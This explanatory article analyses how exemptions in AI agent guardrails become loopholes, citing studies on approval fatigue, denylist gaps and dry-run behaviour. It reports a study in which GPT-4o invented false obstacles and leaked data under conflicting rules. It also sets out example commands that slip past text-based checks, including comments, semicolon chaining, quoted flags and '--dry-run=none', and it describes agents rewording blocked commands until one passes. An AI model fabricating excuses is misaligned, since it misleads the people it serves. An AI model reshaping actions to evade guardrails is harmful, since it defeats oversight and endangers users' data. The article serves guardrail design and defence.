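# How exemptions in AI agent guardrails become loopholes, and how to design them

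## What guardrail rules and their exemptions are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, run commands, query databases, send email or move money. A guardrail is a check outside the agent that reviews each action the model proposes before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Most guardrails work by rules, and most rules have exemptions. A rule might forbid the agent to delete files but let it delete temporary ones, or make it ask before running any command except those on a list of safe ones. People add exemptions because a rule without them blocks a lot of harmless work. But an exemption has to describe harmless actions in terms that software can check, and a harmful action can fit the same description.

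### How a proposed action reaches the guardrail

To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments (for example, the shell tool and the command to type). Only the ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness or runtime, can run the tool. It reads the call and either carries it out or doesn't.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the procedure for a runtime of the same name. A decision function takes the tool, its arguments, the current session state and the policy in force, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. If it returns ALLOW, the call runs. If it returns PROMPT, a person confirms or cancels the call. If it returns DENY, the model receives a message about the refusal and the loop continues, so the model can propose something else.

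A rule in Agentao consists of three tests and an outcome. The tests check the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the session, and the rule matches only if all three pass. The runtime applies the first matching rule, checking in this order: built-in safety checks, the ban on changes in read-only mode, prohibitions for the particular run, the rules of the user or host application, and the defaults of the current mode. If nothing matches, the runtime requests confirmation for tools that require it and allows all other calls.

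Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all agents that write and run code on a programmer's machine, use the same three outcomes under slightly different names, but they differ in which rule wins when several match. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, so an allow rule can remove a tool's default prompt but can't override a deny rule. Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In Gemini CLI, every rule has a priority number and the highest number wins whatever its outcome, according to Google's *Policy engine*, so an allow rule can override a deny rule with a lower number. An auditor therefore needs to know the order of evaluation to tell whether one line of a configuration file works as an exemption to another.

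A rule that asks the user for approval also needs a user present to answer. When Gemini CLI runs unattended, it treats "ask the user" as a denial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also denies calls that need approval in unattended runs that start in Manual mode, unless an allow rule or some other arrangement approves them. Without an exemption, then, an action that needs approval may not run at all in an unattended session.

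Some guardrails can also change an action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines guardrails as monitors that block, rewrite or escalate a proposed action, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents one that can search for a similar call that the policy allows. A rewritten call still either runs or doesn't, so allow, block and ask are enough for what follows.

### Exemption, loophole and omission

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer database and sets up this guardrail, which is invented:

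> Block deletion of customer records unless the command has `--dry-run`, contains the text `tmp/`, or the change was approved.

The base rule is the general prohibition, "block deletion of customer records". Everything after "unless" is exemption. Write *a* for a proposed action. *R(a)* holds when the base rule applies to it, here when the command is a deletion command aimed at customer records. *E(a)* holds when the action meets the exemption condition, here when at least one of the three alternatives is true. Then:

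> The guardrail blocks *a* when *R(a)* holds and *E(a)* does not.

Cedar, a language for writing access policies, builds exemptions into its syntax. A prohibition can have a "when" clause, which states where it applies, and an "unless" clause, which states where it doesn't. One example in Cedar's documentation forbids every action on a private resource unless the person asking owns it. Amazon Web Services uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that an "unless" clause lifts the prohibition without granting permission. Cedar denies any action that no policy permits, so an exempt action still needs a separate permission. In Agentao, by contrast, a call that no rule catches goes ahead if its tool needs no confirmation, so lifting one prohibition may be enough to let the call run.

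The definition does not yet include why the exemption seemed safe. Let *P(a)*, the harmless purpose, mean that action *a* does not cause the harm the base rule exists to prevent. In the example, that harm is the loss of records the company meant to keep. An approved deletion destroys only records that someone responsible decided to delete.

A guardrail usually has no way to test *P(a)* directly, since that would mean working out in advance what the command will do and whether anyone wants it. If it could, there would be little need for *E(a)*. So the author picks something checkable as a stand-in and assumes that whenever *R(a)* and *E(a)* hold, *P(a)* holds too. The loophole is the set of cases where the assumption is false:

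> The loophole is every *a* for which *R(a)* and *E(a)* hold and *P(a)* fails.

The possible cases, looking at this one rule alone, are these:

| Base rule applies, *R(a)* | Exemption condition met, *E(a)* | Harmless, *P(a)* | What the rule does | Name for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | blocks | correct block |
| yes | no | yes | blocks | false positive |
| yes | yes | yes | lets through | exemption working as intended |
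| yes | yes | no | lets through | loophole |
| no | either | no | lets through | omission |
| no | either | yes | lets through | ordinary work |

An agent can exploit a loophole even when the guardrail's software enforces every rule correctly. *LEANGUARD*, for example, includes a proof that its decision procedure matches the formal meaning of the policy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents running on five Qwen models made at least 33 calls forbidden by the policy without a guardrail, and none with *LEANGUARD* in place. But this count leaves out actions in a loophole, because the policy permits them by definition, and a proof that software follows a policy can't show that the policy's exemptions are sound.

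The invented guardrail has three alternatives joined by "or", so by this definition its loophole contains every harmful deletion that any of them allows. Adding a fourth alternative can therefore enlarge the loophole but never shrink it. The reverse is true of adding a further requirement with "and".

A guardrail can also fail by omission, when its base rule doesn't cover a harmful action. If the agent emails the whole customer list to a stranger, the example guardrail doesn't stop it, because the base rule is about deletion and nobody thought to list disclosure. Loopholes and omissions both produce false negatives, harmful actions that are let through, but they differ for whoever maintains the rules. An exemption has wording, and usually an author and a reason, so an auditor can find it and ask what it was for, while an omission has no text to examine. Philosophers of law draw a similar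 line between a strong permission, which some norm states, and a weak one, which exists only because no norm forbids the act. Closing a loophole means narrowing the exemption, while closing an omission means widening the base rule or adding a new one.

The kind of mistake found in a guardrail depends partly on whether it blocks or allows actions by default. An allowlist, a list of patterns that pass without review, is in effect a list of exemptions from a general ban, so a harmful action that gets through has matched an entry and used a loophole. A denylist blocks listed patterns and lets everything else pass, so its typical failure is the omission of a harmful pattern.

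### What triggers an exemption

The three alternatives in the invented guardrail stand for three kinds of trigger: a flag, matched text and a condition.

A flag is an option in a command that changes how the program behaves. `--dry-run` conventionally requests a dry run, in which the program is supposed to report what it would do without doing it. Anthropic gives a sample allow rule for Claude Code that also depends on a flag, letting through commands that end in `--version`. Whoever writes a flag exemption relies on the program to behave as the flag specifies.

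Matched text is a string that the guardrail looks for in a command, file path or web address. The string need not affect what any program does. The example relies on the assumption that a command containing `tmp/`, a common name for a folder of temporary files, touches only scratch copies. Exemptions for certain web domains, or for commands that begin with certain words, also rely on matched text.

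A condition is a fact about the circumstances of the action. It may concern approval, as in the invented guardrail, or the place where the action happens, or the environment it runs in:

- Approval: in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier (a second model that judges each action) reviews what the agent proposes, a user's explicit request can clear some blocks. Anthropic gives the example of force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. Telling the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it, and asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.
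- Place: Claude Code reads files without asking as long as they lie inside the folder where it is working, or in others that the user has added.
- Environment: Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach whatever command it receives. With the sandbox on, Anthropic explains, commands inside it run by default without the usual prompt, because the boundary substitutes for the question.

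In Agentao's scheme, flags and matched text are tests on the arguments of a call, while conditions such as whether somebody approved a deletion or whether a sandbox is running are mostly tests on the state. A guardrail can check for a flag or a string by reading the proposed call, which the model wrote, but it has to get facts about the state from somewhere else. State can include the past. Policies in *LEANGUARD* can refer to earlier steps, so a rule could, for instance, allow a refund only after an identity check.

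Some base rules don't allow exemptions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses "soft" blocks, which an exemption or the user's explicit intent can override, and "hard" blocks, which Anthropic describes as unconditional.

### A working set of exemptions: Claude Code

In Manual mode, Claude Code's base rule is to ask the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Exemptions let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists them by type of tool. The table below adds each exemption's trigger and the assumption the exemption appears to rest on, which Anthropic's table does not state.

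| Exemption | Question it skips | Trigger | Apparent assumption | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in read-only commands | May the agent run this command? | text, sometimes flags | the command only looks at things | built in |
| Preapproved documentation domains | May it fetch this page? | text (the domain) | fetching public documentation does no harm | built in |
| The agent's own plan and memory files | May it edit this file? | condition (place) | the file holds the agent's notes and not the user's work | built in |
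| "Don't ask again" for a command | May it run this command? | approval once, then text | later commands that match are as acceptable as the first | permanent, per repository and command |
| "Don't ask again" for a domain | May it fetch this page? | approval once, then text | other pages on the domain are as acceptable | permanent, per repository and domain |
| "Don't ask again" for web search | May it search the web? | approval once | later searches are as acceptable | permanent, per repository |
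| "Don't ask again" for file edits | May it edit this file? | approval once | later edits in the same session are as acceptable | until the session ends |

The read-only commands include `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, `cat`, which prints a file, and forms of the version-control program `git` that change nothing. Users can't edit this built-in set, but Anthropic notes that they can bring the question back for any command in it with an ask or deny rule. The exemption for documentation domains is similar, but it applies to only one tool. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the tool for fetching web pages skips the question for these domains, but commands in the sandbox do not inherit the list.

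Saved rules involve two triggers, the user's approval and a text match. Anthropic's sample prompt is a request for permission to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. One of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. A user who chooses it is looking at one command, but Claude Code stores a text exemption for every command that begins with those words, in every future session in that repository. Anthropic limits the option to prompts that can show everything the saved rule would allow, so users can see how broad the rule is before they approve it. Codex has a comparable feature. According to OpenAI, when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes a rule to a file and skips the prompt in future runs.

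Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode rather than manual mode, unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, the classifier decides most of the permission requests that used to go to the user. A fixed allowlist of tools that can't modify anything and the user's own always-allow rules still apply before the classifier, and Anthropic reports that most actions pass at that stage. Claude Code suspends saved rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but by default it keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`, and the classifier never checks the commands they allow.

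## Deciding whether an exemption is worth granting

A guardrail that flags too much can be less safe as well as slower. People have to review what it flags, and someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands will probably look less closely at the next one. Exempting harmless actions leaves reviewers more attention for the rest, but it also opens a loophole. Whether the exemption is worth granting depends on how well people review with and without it, and on how many harmful actions end up fitting it.

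Some exemptions are easy to justify. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes built-in exceptions for actions that match the classifier's block rules but do no harm, such as installing packages the project already declares or pushing changes to the session's working branch. Many coding tasks would stall without these exceptions.

### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on human review. The article explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and poor results for manual review strengthened its argument for the classifier.

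Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Careful reviewers could have a rate this high, because if 99% of flagged commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

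Better evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them, comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 it allowed, testers refused 6 and approved 110.

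The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so 13.6% may be too low for an engineer with access to a production database. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a few people always review carefully or many do so occasionally. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

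In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to commands. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues note that skipping the review can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, but 21% of developers often skipped it when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

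Part of the trouble is that prompts can show too little for users to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some involving both. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and seeing fewer prompts would not make that request easier to judge.

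### The exemptions users write for themselves

Users who tire of prompts can write their own exemptions. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules appear to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it receives, so a rule that allows every `python` command lets an agent run anything it can write in Python, including a script that deletes the files another rule protects. If the figures are shares of all active users, the more natural reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half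 did.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

Given these figures, a proposed exemption should be compared with what users may do if it is refused, rather than with the careful review of every action that the guardrail's maintainer may imagine. Half of them may write a rule for `python` and review almost nothing. In that case, a narrow exemption that keeps the remaining prompts tolerable would be safer if it stopped users from writing broader ones. Anthropic's figures don't show whether it would.

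### Giving the agent an honest way out

Strict rules can also affect what an agent tells people. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a June study from J.P. Morgan AI Research, examined what happens when no honest response satisfies all of an agent's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help with a customer's request, but the surrounding software did not allow the step that would fulfil it, such as opening the billing record. Another model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then closed off honest replies one by one by removing the billing data, forbidding the agent to drop its assigned character, and stopping it from citing policy and finally from retracting earlier claims.

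At the first four levels of pressure, with honest replies still available, the model fabricated nothing in 360 turns. In six of eight further 60-turn sessions, run at two of the higher levels, the model invented obstacles such as an audit restriction or a delay in the billing system. Those six sessions each had between 1 and 30 turns with fabrications. At the higher of the two levels, the instructions included sample excuses and fragments of error messages, which gave the model material for some of its fabrications.

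This supports giving agents a way out, but it doesn't show that the way out should be an exemption from the base rule. When the model had ways out, it didn't always use good ones. In 62 of the 360 turns, it leaked data from its instructions or the conversation. Letting it open the billing record would have ended the conflict by giving up the protection.

The compliance officer role suggests a simpler remedy. In that role, the agent could use formal phrases, such as saying that it was not authorised to comment. It was the only one of five banking roles in which the agent didn't fabricate at the lower of the two levels, though at the higher level it fabricated in all five. So the rules to relax are probably the ones about speech: always help, stay in character, never mention the restrictions. An agent that can say "I'm blocked" or hand the case to a person has an honest option without any new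 permission to act.

Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user. The evidence for such exits is still limited, since Rodríguez and colleagues ran few sessions and tested only one model, which is now old.

### A break-even calculation

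Suppose a rule flags 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. If people review all 1,000 and catch harmful ones at the testers' rate of 13.6%, they stop 1.36 of the 10 on average and let 8.64 through.

If an exemption then clears 900 harmless actions and 1 harmful one, reviewers see 99 actions instead of 1,000, and 9 of those are harmful. Suppose they catch half of the harmful ones because they have so much less to read. They miss 4.5, and the exemption lets through 1 more, for a total of 5.5. The exemption has improved safety and saved 901 interruptions.

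That result assumes the other nine harmful actions stay as they were. An agent may reword a blocked command until something passes, or an attacker who has read the rule may write instructions that produce the exempt form. Let *s* be the share of the nine that someone or something reshapes to fit the exemption. Those 9*s* actions all get through, and reviewers miss half of the rest:

> Harmful actions let through = 1 + 9*s* + ½ × 9(1 − *s*) = 5.5 + 4.5*s*

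Setting this equal to 8.64 gives *s* ≈ 0.70. The exemption lets through less harm than reviewing everything when *s* is below that value, and more when it is above. At *s* = 1, all ten harmful actions get through.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch half of what they still see. If they catch a share *c* instead, the exemption is worth granting only when 9*c*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1.36.

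| Share caught after the exemption, *c* | Harmful actions let through if *s* = 0 | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 7.75 | 0.40 |
| 17% | 8.47 | 0.11 |
| 13.6% (no improvement) | 8.78 | none: the exemption never pays |

The 17% row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Assuming that rested reviewers catch half of harmful actions looks optimistic by comparison. If 17% is the best they can do, the exemption stops helping once about one in nine harmful actions is altered to fit it.

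There is still reason to expect some improvement beyond the effect of rest, because the exemption raises the harmful share of what reviewers see from 1% to 9%, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory search task in which people missed 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 7% of those that appeared half the time. Going from 1% to 10% cut misses by nearly half, and the same proportional cut in the example would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 54%. But the same change raised catches by only a fifth, from 70% to 84%, and a proportional gain of that size would raise the example's catch rate from 13.6% to about 16%. The laboratory result doesn't show which of these proportions would carry over to the example.

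*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more likely to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change consistently. The shift was smaller when people weren't told after each trial whether they were right. Users who approve commands seldom find out right away whether they were right, so they may also benefit less when harmful commands become more common.

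Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether clinicians heed warnings less when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of acting on a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit. They also cite earlier research, including an influential review, that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one medical centre, where 92% of alerts had turned out to be clinically insignificant, cut the number of alerts by 75% and acceptance improved.

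*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a simulation that assumes fatigue instead of measuring it. Selective prompting had only a small advantage, with attacks succeeding 31% of the time, compared with 35% when the system prompted for every action. Most of the attacks that succeeded under selective prompting used actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

The evidence supports the direction of the assumption but not its size. Someone weighing a real exemption needs to know their own reviewers' catch rate, and should be wary of any argument for the exemption that holds only at a 50% catch rate.

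The value of *s* is harder to estimate, and the usual way of testing a guardrail doesn't measure it. To find its false negative rate, a team typically takes a fixed set of recorded actions, labels the harmful ones and counts how many get through. In the example, with reviewers who catch half, this gives a rate of 55% with the exemption and 86.4% without the exemption. But the agent proposed those actions before the exemption existed, so it couldn't have adapted any of them to fit. Testing on them is equivalent to assuming that *s* is zero, and the result will stay at 55% even if every harmful action in live use now fits the exemption. To estimate *s*, the team has to watch what agents do after a guardrail refuses an action.

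### Alternatives to an exemption

Before granting an exemption, a maintainer can check whether the base rule is too broad. Suppose most of the 900 harmless actions are deletions in a test database. Instead of exempting commands that contain certain text, the maintainer could rewrite the rule to cover only the production database. If the narrower rule allows the same 901 actions, the calculation is the same, and the harmful action is now an omission from the rule instead of a loophole. The rewrite helps only if the new rule depends on something more closely tied to the harm. An agent can easily add `tmp/` to a command, but it has more trouble changing which database a connection reaches. Anthropic made this kind of change to auto mode's classifier, which now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and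 a leak in another.

In a sandbox with no route to the customer database, no rephrasing will let an agent delete a customer record, so prompts about such deletions are unnecessary. Willison favours this general approach, in which agents have no access to tools or data that could do harm. But sandboxes need upkeep. Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured, and that anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that skipping prompts inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A sandbox also doesn't protect whatever the agent needs inside it.

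The remaining option is to make the action reversible. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check partly because the user can review the edits later through version control. For the invented guardrail, the company could keep deleted customer records for thirty days in a store that the agent can't reach. It could then restore any records deleted by mistake, so a generous exemption would do much less damage.

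The timing of an undo matters. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container without network access and shows a model a summary of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. Of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, 6.7% ended harmfully with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems.

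One of the six, YoloFS, shows the agent what changed after each command and leaves it to the agent to undo those changes. With YoloFS, 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. The researchers' explanation is that nobody can take back a credential once an agent has sent it. The gap is about ten tasks, and each system attempted each task only once, so the result is better read as "no improvement" than as "worse".

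On another set of 102 tasks, where the harm was a deleted or overwritten file, undoing the change did help. Harmful outcomes fell from 71.6% without approval to 35.3% with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. None of these tasks included an attacker who adapts to the system, so the figures may make every system in the comparison look safer than it is.

Some actions are hard to sandbox or undo. An agent that emails customers has to reach the outside world, and it can't take back a message that contained the wrong person's records. For an exemption that covers such actions, a low *s* matters most, and a maintainer who can't estimate *s* has good reason to keep the prompt.

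## How flag and text exemptions fail

How many harmful actions fit an exemption depends largely on what the exemption tests. Two of the invented guardrail's three alternative conditions, the flag `--dry-run` and the text `tmp/`, test only the words of the proposed command. The model writes those words, so it supplies the evidence for its own exemption. It may meet a condition by accident, for example by sending a log file to a temporary folder, as programmers often do.

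### Text in the wrong place

Suppose the company's agent deletes records with an invented program called `custdb`. Each command below deletes live customer records, but the guardrail allows it because the command contains `tmp/`.

| Where the text is | Command | What `tmp/` does there |
|---|---|---|
| a comment | `custdb delete --all # copies are in tmp/` | nothing, because the shell (the program that reads and runs typed commands) skips everything after `#` |
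| a name | `custdb delete not-tmp/customers` | forms the end of a longer folder name |
| an unrelated argument | `custdb delete --all --log tmp/out.txt` | tells the program where to write its log |

The author of the exemption meant "deletes only temporary files" and wrote "contains `tmp/`". The guardrail can check only what the author wrote.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of mistakes that can make software or hardware vulnerable, lists this one as *CWE-777*, regular expressions without anchors. A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and an anchor ties the pattern to the beginning or end of the input. Without anchors, harmful text can sit before or after the part that matches. A plain search for `tmp/` has the same fault. MITRE advises programmers to anchor both ends of the pattern, work out what it will and won't match, and check how their software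 handles multi-line input, since some packages match only a single line by default.

Anchoring helps only if the author ties the pattern to the right part of the command, which here is the argument that names what to delete. A guardrail that requires this argument to begin with `tmp/` blocks all three commands in the table. It still allows `custdb delete tmp/../live/customers`, because `..` means the folder above and takes the path back out of `tmp/`. To block that command, the guardrail has to work out which folder the path leads to and check that location as well as the text.

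A wildcard, such as the asterisk in Claude Code's saved rules, leaves part of a pattern open on purpose. Suppose the company exempts `custdb delete tmp/*` and expects the asterisk to match one file name. If the guardrail compares the whole command as a single string, the asterisk also matches spaces and further arguments, so the guardrail allows `custdb delete tmp/old live/customers`.

Narrower patterns can block harmless commands. `./tmp/old` and `tmp/old` refer to the same file, but a rule that exempts only paths beginning with `tmp/` blocks deletion of the first. Enough false positives like this may lead users to write a broader rule of their own.

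### When the pattern is right and the exemption is wrong

Suppose the company has fixed all of this, and the guardrail now recognises deletions inside `tmp/` without error. During a migration, someone moves the only copy of last year's customer records into that folder. The agent then clears the folder, and the guardrail lets it delete the records because the exemption applies exactly as its author intended.

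This mistake comes under MITRE's *CWE-183*, which describes a list of allowed inputs that includes something unsafe because its author assumed it was safe. MITRE treats the two weaknesses as closely related, and one exemption can have both, but the repairs differ. An unanchored pattern accepts more than its author realises, so the author should rewrite the pattern. An overly permissive list may accept exactly what its author intended, in which case the author has to narrow or remove the entry, because a more careful pattern for the same entry would still accept the unsafe input.

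The migration example also shows a limit on every exemption that tests only text. Write *t* for the text of a command and *w* for the state of the system when the command runs. The exemption condition depends on the text alone, so it is *E(t)*. Whether the action is harmless depends on both, so it is *P(t, w)*. On Monday, when `tmp/` holds spare copies, `custdb delete tmp/export` is harmless. On Friday, after the migration, it is not:

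> *P(t, Monday)* holds and *P(t, Friday)* fails, but *E(t)* is the same on both days.

The command is identical on both days, so any text exemption must either allow it on both or block it on both, even with a more sophisticated pattern.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, make the same distinction in their formal model of denylists. They define a rule as a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns a match or no match, and an operation as a function from one state of the machine to the next. A rule therefore checks only how a command is written, while the operation the command performs is not determined until it runs.

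A text exemption can still be sound if the command is harmless in every state the system is likely to be in. A command that prints a program's version number nearly meets this standard. An exemption for a command that deletes a folder's contents would also need a condition on what the folder contains.

### When the guardrail and the shell read a command differently

A guardrail usually checks a command as a line of text and then passes the line to a shell. The shell splits the line into commands and arguments by its own rules and replaces some parts before running anything. If the guardrail interprets the line differently, it can approve one action while the shell carries out another.

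Suppose the guardrail divides commands only at spaces. It could then misread each of these:

- `custdb delete tmp/old; custdb delete --all`. The guardrail sees one command whose target is in `tmp/`. The shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command and runs two, the second of which deletes everything.
- `custdb delete --all --note "did a --dry-run first"`. The guardrail finds `--dry-run` among the words. The shell passes the quoted sentence to the program as the text of a note, so the program never receives the flag.
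- `custdb delete tmp/$TARGET`. The guardrail sees a path that begins with `tmp/`. The shell replaces `$TARGET` with a stored value, and that value may lead to another folder.

Anchors don't solve this, because they control where a pattern matches within the text and the disagreement is about what the text means.

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five security advisories on agent tools from 13 to 16 October 2026. In two of them, an allowlist check interpreted a command differently from the shell that ran it. Two cases can't show how common the fault is. But one of the two products already used a dedicated parser for shell commands, so replacing a crude text search with a parser doesn't guarantee that the guardrail and the shell will interpret a command the same way.

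It is safer to split the command only once. The guardrail separates the program from its arguments and checks both, and the runtime then starts that program with exactly those arguments, without a shell. The program therefore receives what the guardrail checked, although the check still doesn't establish what the program will do. This is less convenient for the agent, which can no longer chain commands or use shell variables in the usual way.

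### Broad exemptions with exceptions

Authors sometimes do the opposite and exempt everything except the commands they list as dangerous. The company might exempt every `custdb` command except `delete`. If `custdb` also has a command that merges two customers into one, and another that replaces the database with an imported file, the agent can still use either one to destroy records.

This problem predates AI agents. On Unix-like systems, the program sudo lets chosen users run commands with another user's rights, usually the administrator's. In its rules file, sudoers, the keyword ALL grants every command and an exclamation mark excludes particular ones. The manual text in CentOS's 2013 *sudo 1.8.6p3 ALL with negation manupdate.patch* warns that using the two together to allow "all but a few" commands "rarely works as intended".

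Denylists for AI agents have the same weakness. Chen and Lin examined 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. Among the lists that blocked a command for a given kind of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one other command that performs it.

A single missed command puts a list in that group, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would come across a gap in ordinary work. Chen and Lin also had to infer each list's purpose from the commands it blocked, and some gaps may be deliberate, because commands with several uses are hard to do without. But they used a language model to propose missing commands and confirmed each one by running it in a sandbox, so the gaps are real, and there are probably more that the model didn't propose. Adding entries is not a promising fix, because a typical list that already blocked some file reading would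 need 217 more commands to block it completely on their standard Linux test system.

The problem also occurs in professionally maintained lists. Chen and Lin found a gap in the built-in list that Claude Code's auto mode uses to decide which saved rules to suspend, and they reported it to Anthropic.

Omissions from a denylist become part of a loophole when the list defines the exceptions to a broad exemption. An author who exempts all but a few `custdb` commands has to know every way `custdb` can destroy a record, including any its developers add later, whereas an author who exempts three named commands only has to understand those three.

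### Dry-run flags

Even if `--dry-run` is a real flag in the proposed command and reaches the program, the exemption still depends on the program behaving as its developers promised, which the guardrail does not control. The program may ignore the flag, apply it only in part, or take an instruction from elsewhere that overrides it.

A program without a dry-run mode may reject `--dry-run` with an error, which is harmless, or it may ignore the flag and delete the records. The hypothetical exemption applies to any deletion command with `--dry-run`, so it is safe only if every program that can delete a customer record either supports the flag or rejects it.

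Ansible, a tool that configures many computers from a file of tasks, has a safer default in its dry run, called check mode. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, a module (the component that carries out a task) does nothing and reports nothing in check mode if it doesn't support it. Tasks that depend on the results of earlier tasks may produce no output either. Skipping unsupported modules prevents unwanted changes, but someone who reads the preview before approving the real run may see fewer changes than the real run will make.

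GNU make honours its dry-run flag only in part. Programmers use make to build software from a makefile, a file of recipes that consist of shell commands. With the option `-n`, make prints the recipes it would run instead of running them. But according to the GNU manual, it still runs lines that carry a special mark, lines that call make again, and recipes it needs to update other makefiles that the main one includes. These exceptions are useful, since make can't preview the work in a subfolder without calling itself there. They also mean that whether `make -n` is harmless depends on the makefile, which a coding agent can often edit.

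Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other infrastructure, has a plan command with a narrower guarantee. The command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and proposes changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* confirms that it doesn't carry them out. But HashiCorp's *Security model* explains that planning, like applying, can execute arbitrary code in the temporary environment where Terraform runs, with access to the same variables, configuration and stored state. For security purposes, HashiCorp therefore treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write. It offers the plan permission to protect against accidental runs, not to stop a malicious person from reaching sensitive data.

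The promise also depends partly on people outside HashiCorp. Terraform fetches external information through extensions called data sources. HashiCorp's *Data sources* describes them as "intended to have no side-effects", which is an instruction to the developers who write them.

A dry run can cause harm even when it works as designed. For example, a saved Terraform plan contains any sensitive values in readable form, so the preview creates a file that somebody has to protect. In the invented company, a dry run of `custdb delete --all` might print the name and address of every customer whose record it would delete. It deletes nothing, but the agent now has a copy of the customer list, a risk that whoever writes a dry-run exemption could easily miss.

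In Ansible, a playbook can set a task to run normally even when the user passes the check-mode flag, so the task still changes the system. The command has the right flag, but the setting that overrides it is in a file the guardrail may never read. The marked lines in a makefile have the same effect.

A flag's own value can cancel it too. The command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, has a dry-run flag that takes a value. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018) allows three values: `client` prints the request without sending it, `server` sends it for processing without saving the result, and `none` means no dry run. If `custdb` followed the same convention, `custdb delete --all --dry-run=none` would contain the approved flag and still delete every record.

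The meaning of a flag can also change between versions. The same Kubernetes design keeps the old meaning of a bare `--dry-run` for a few releases, then requires users to give the flag a value. A guardrail author who tested the flag on one version can't assume it behaves the same way in others.

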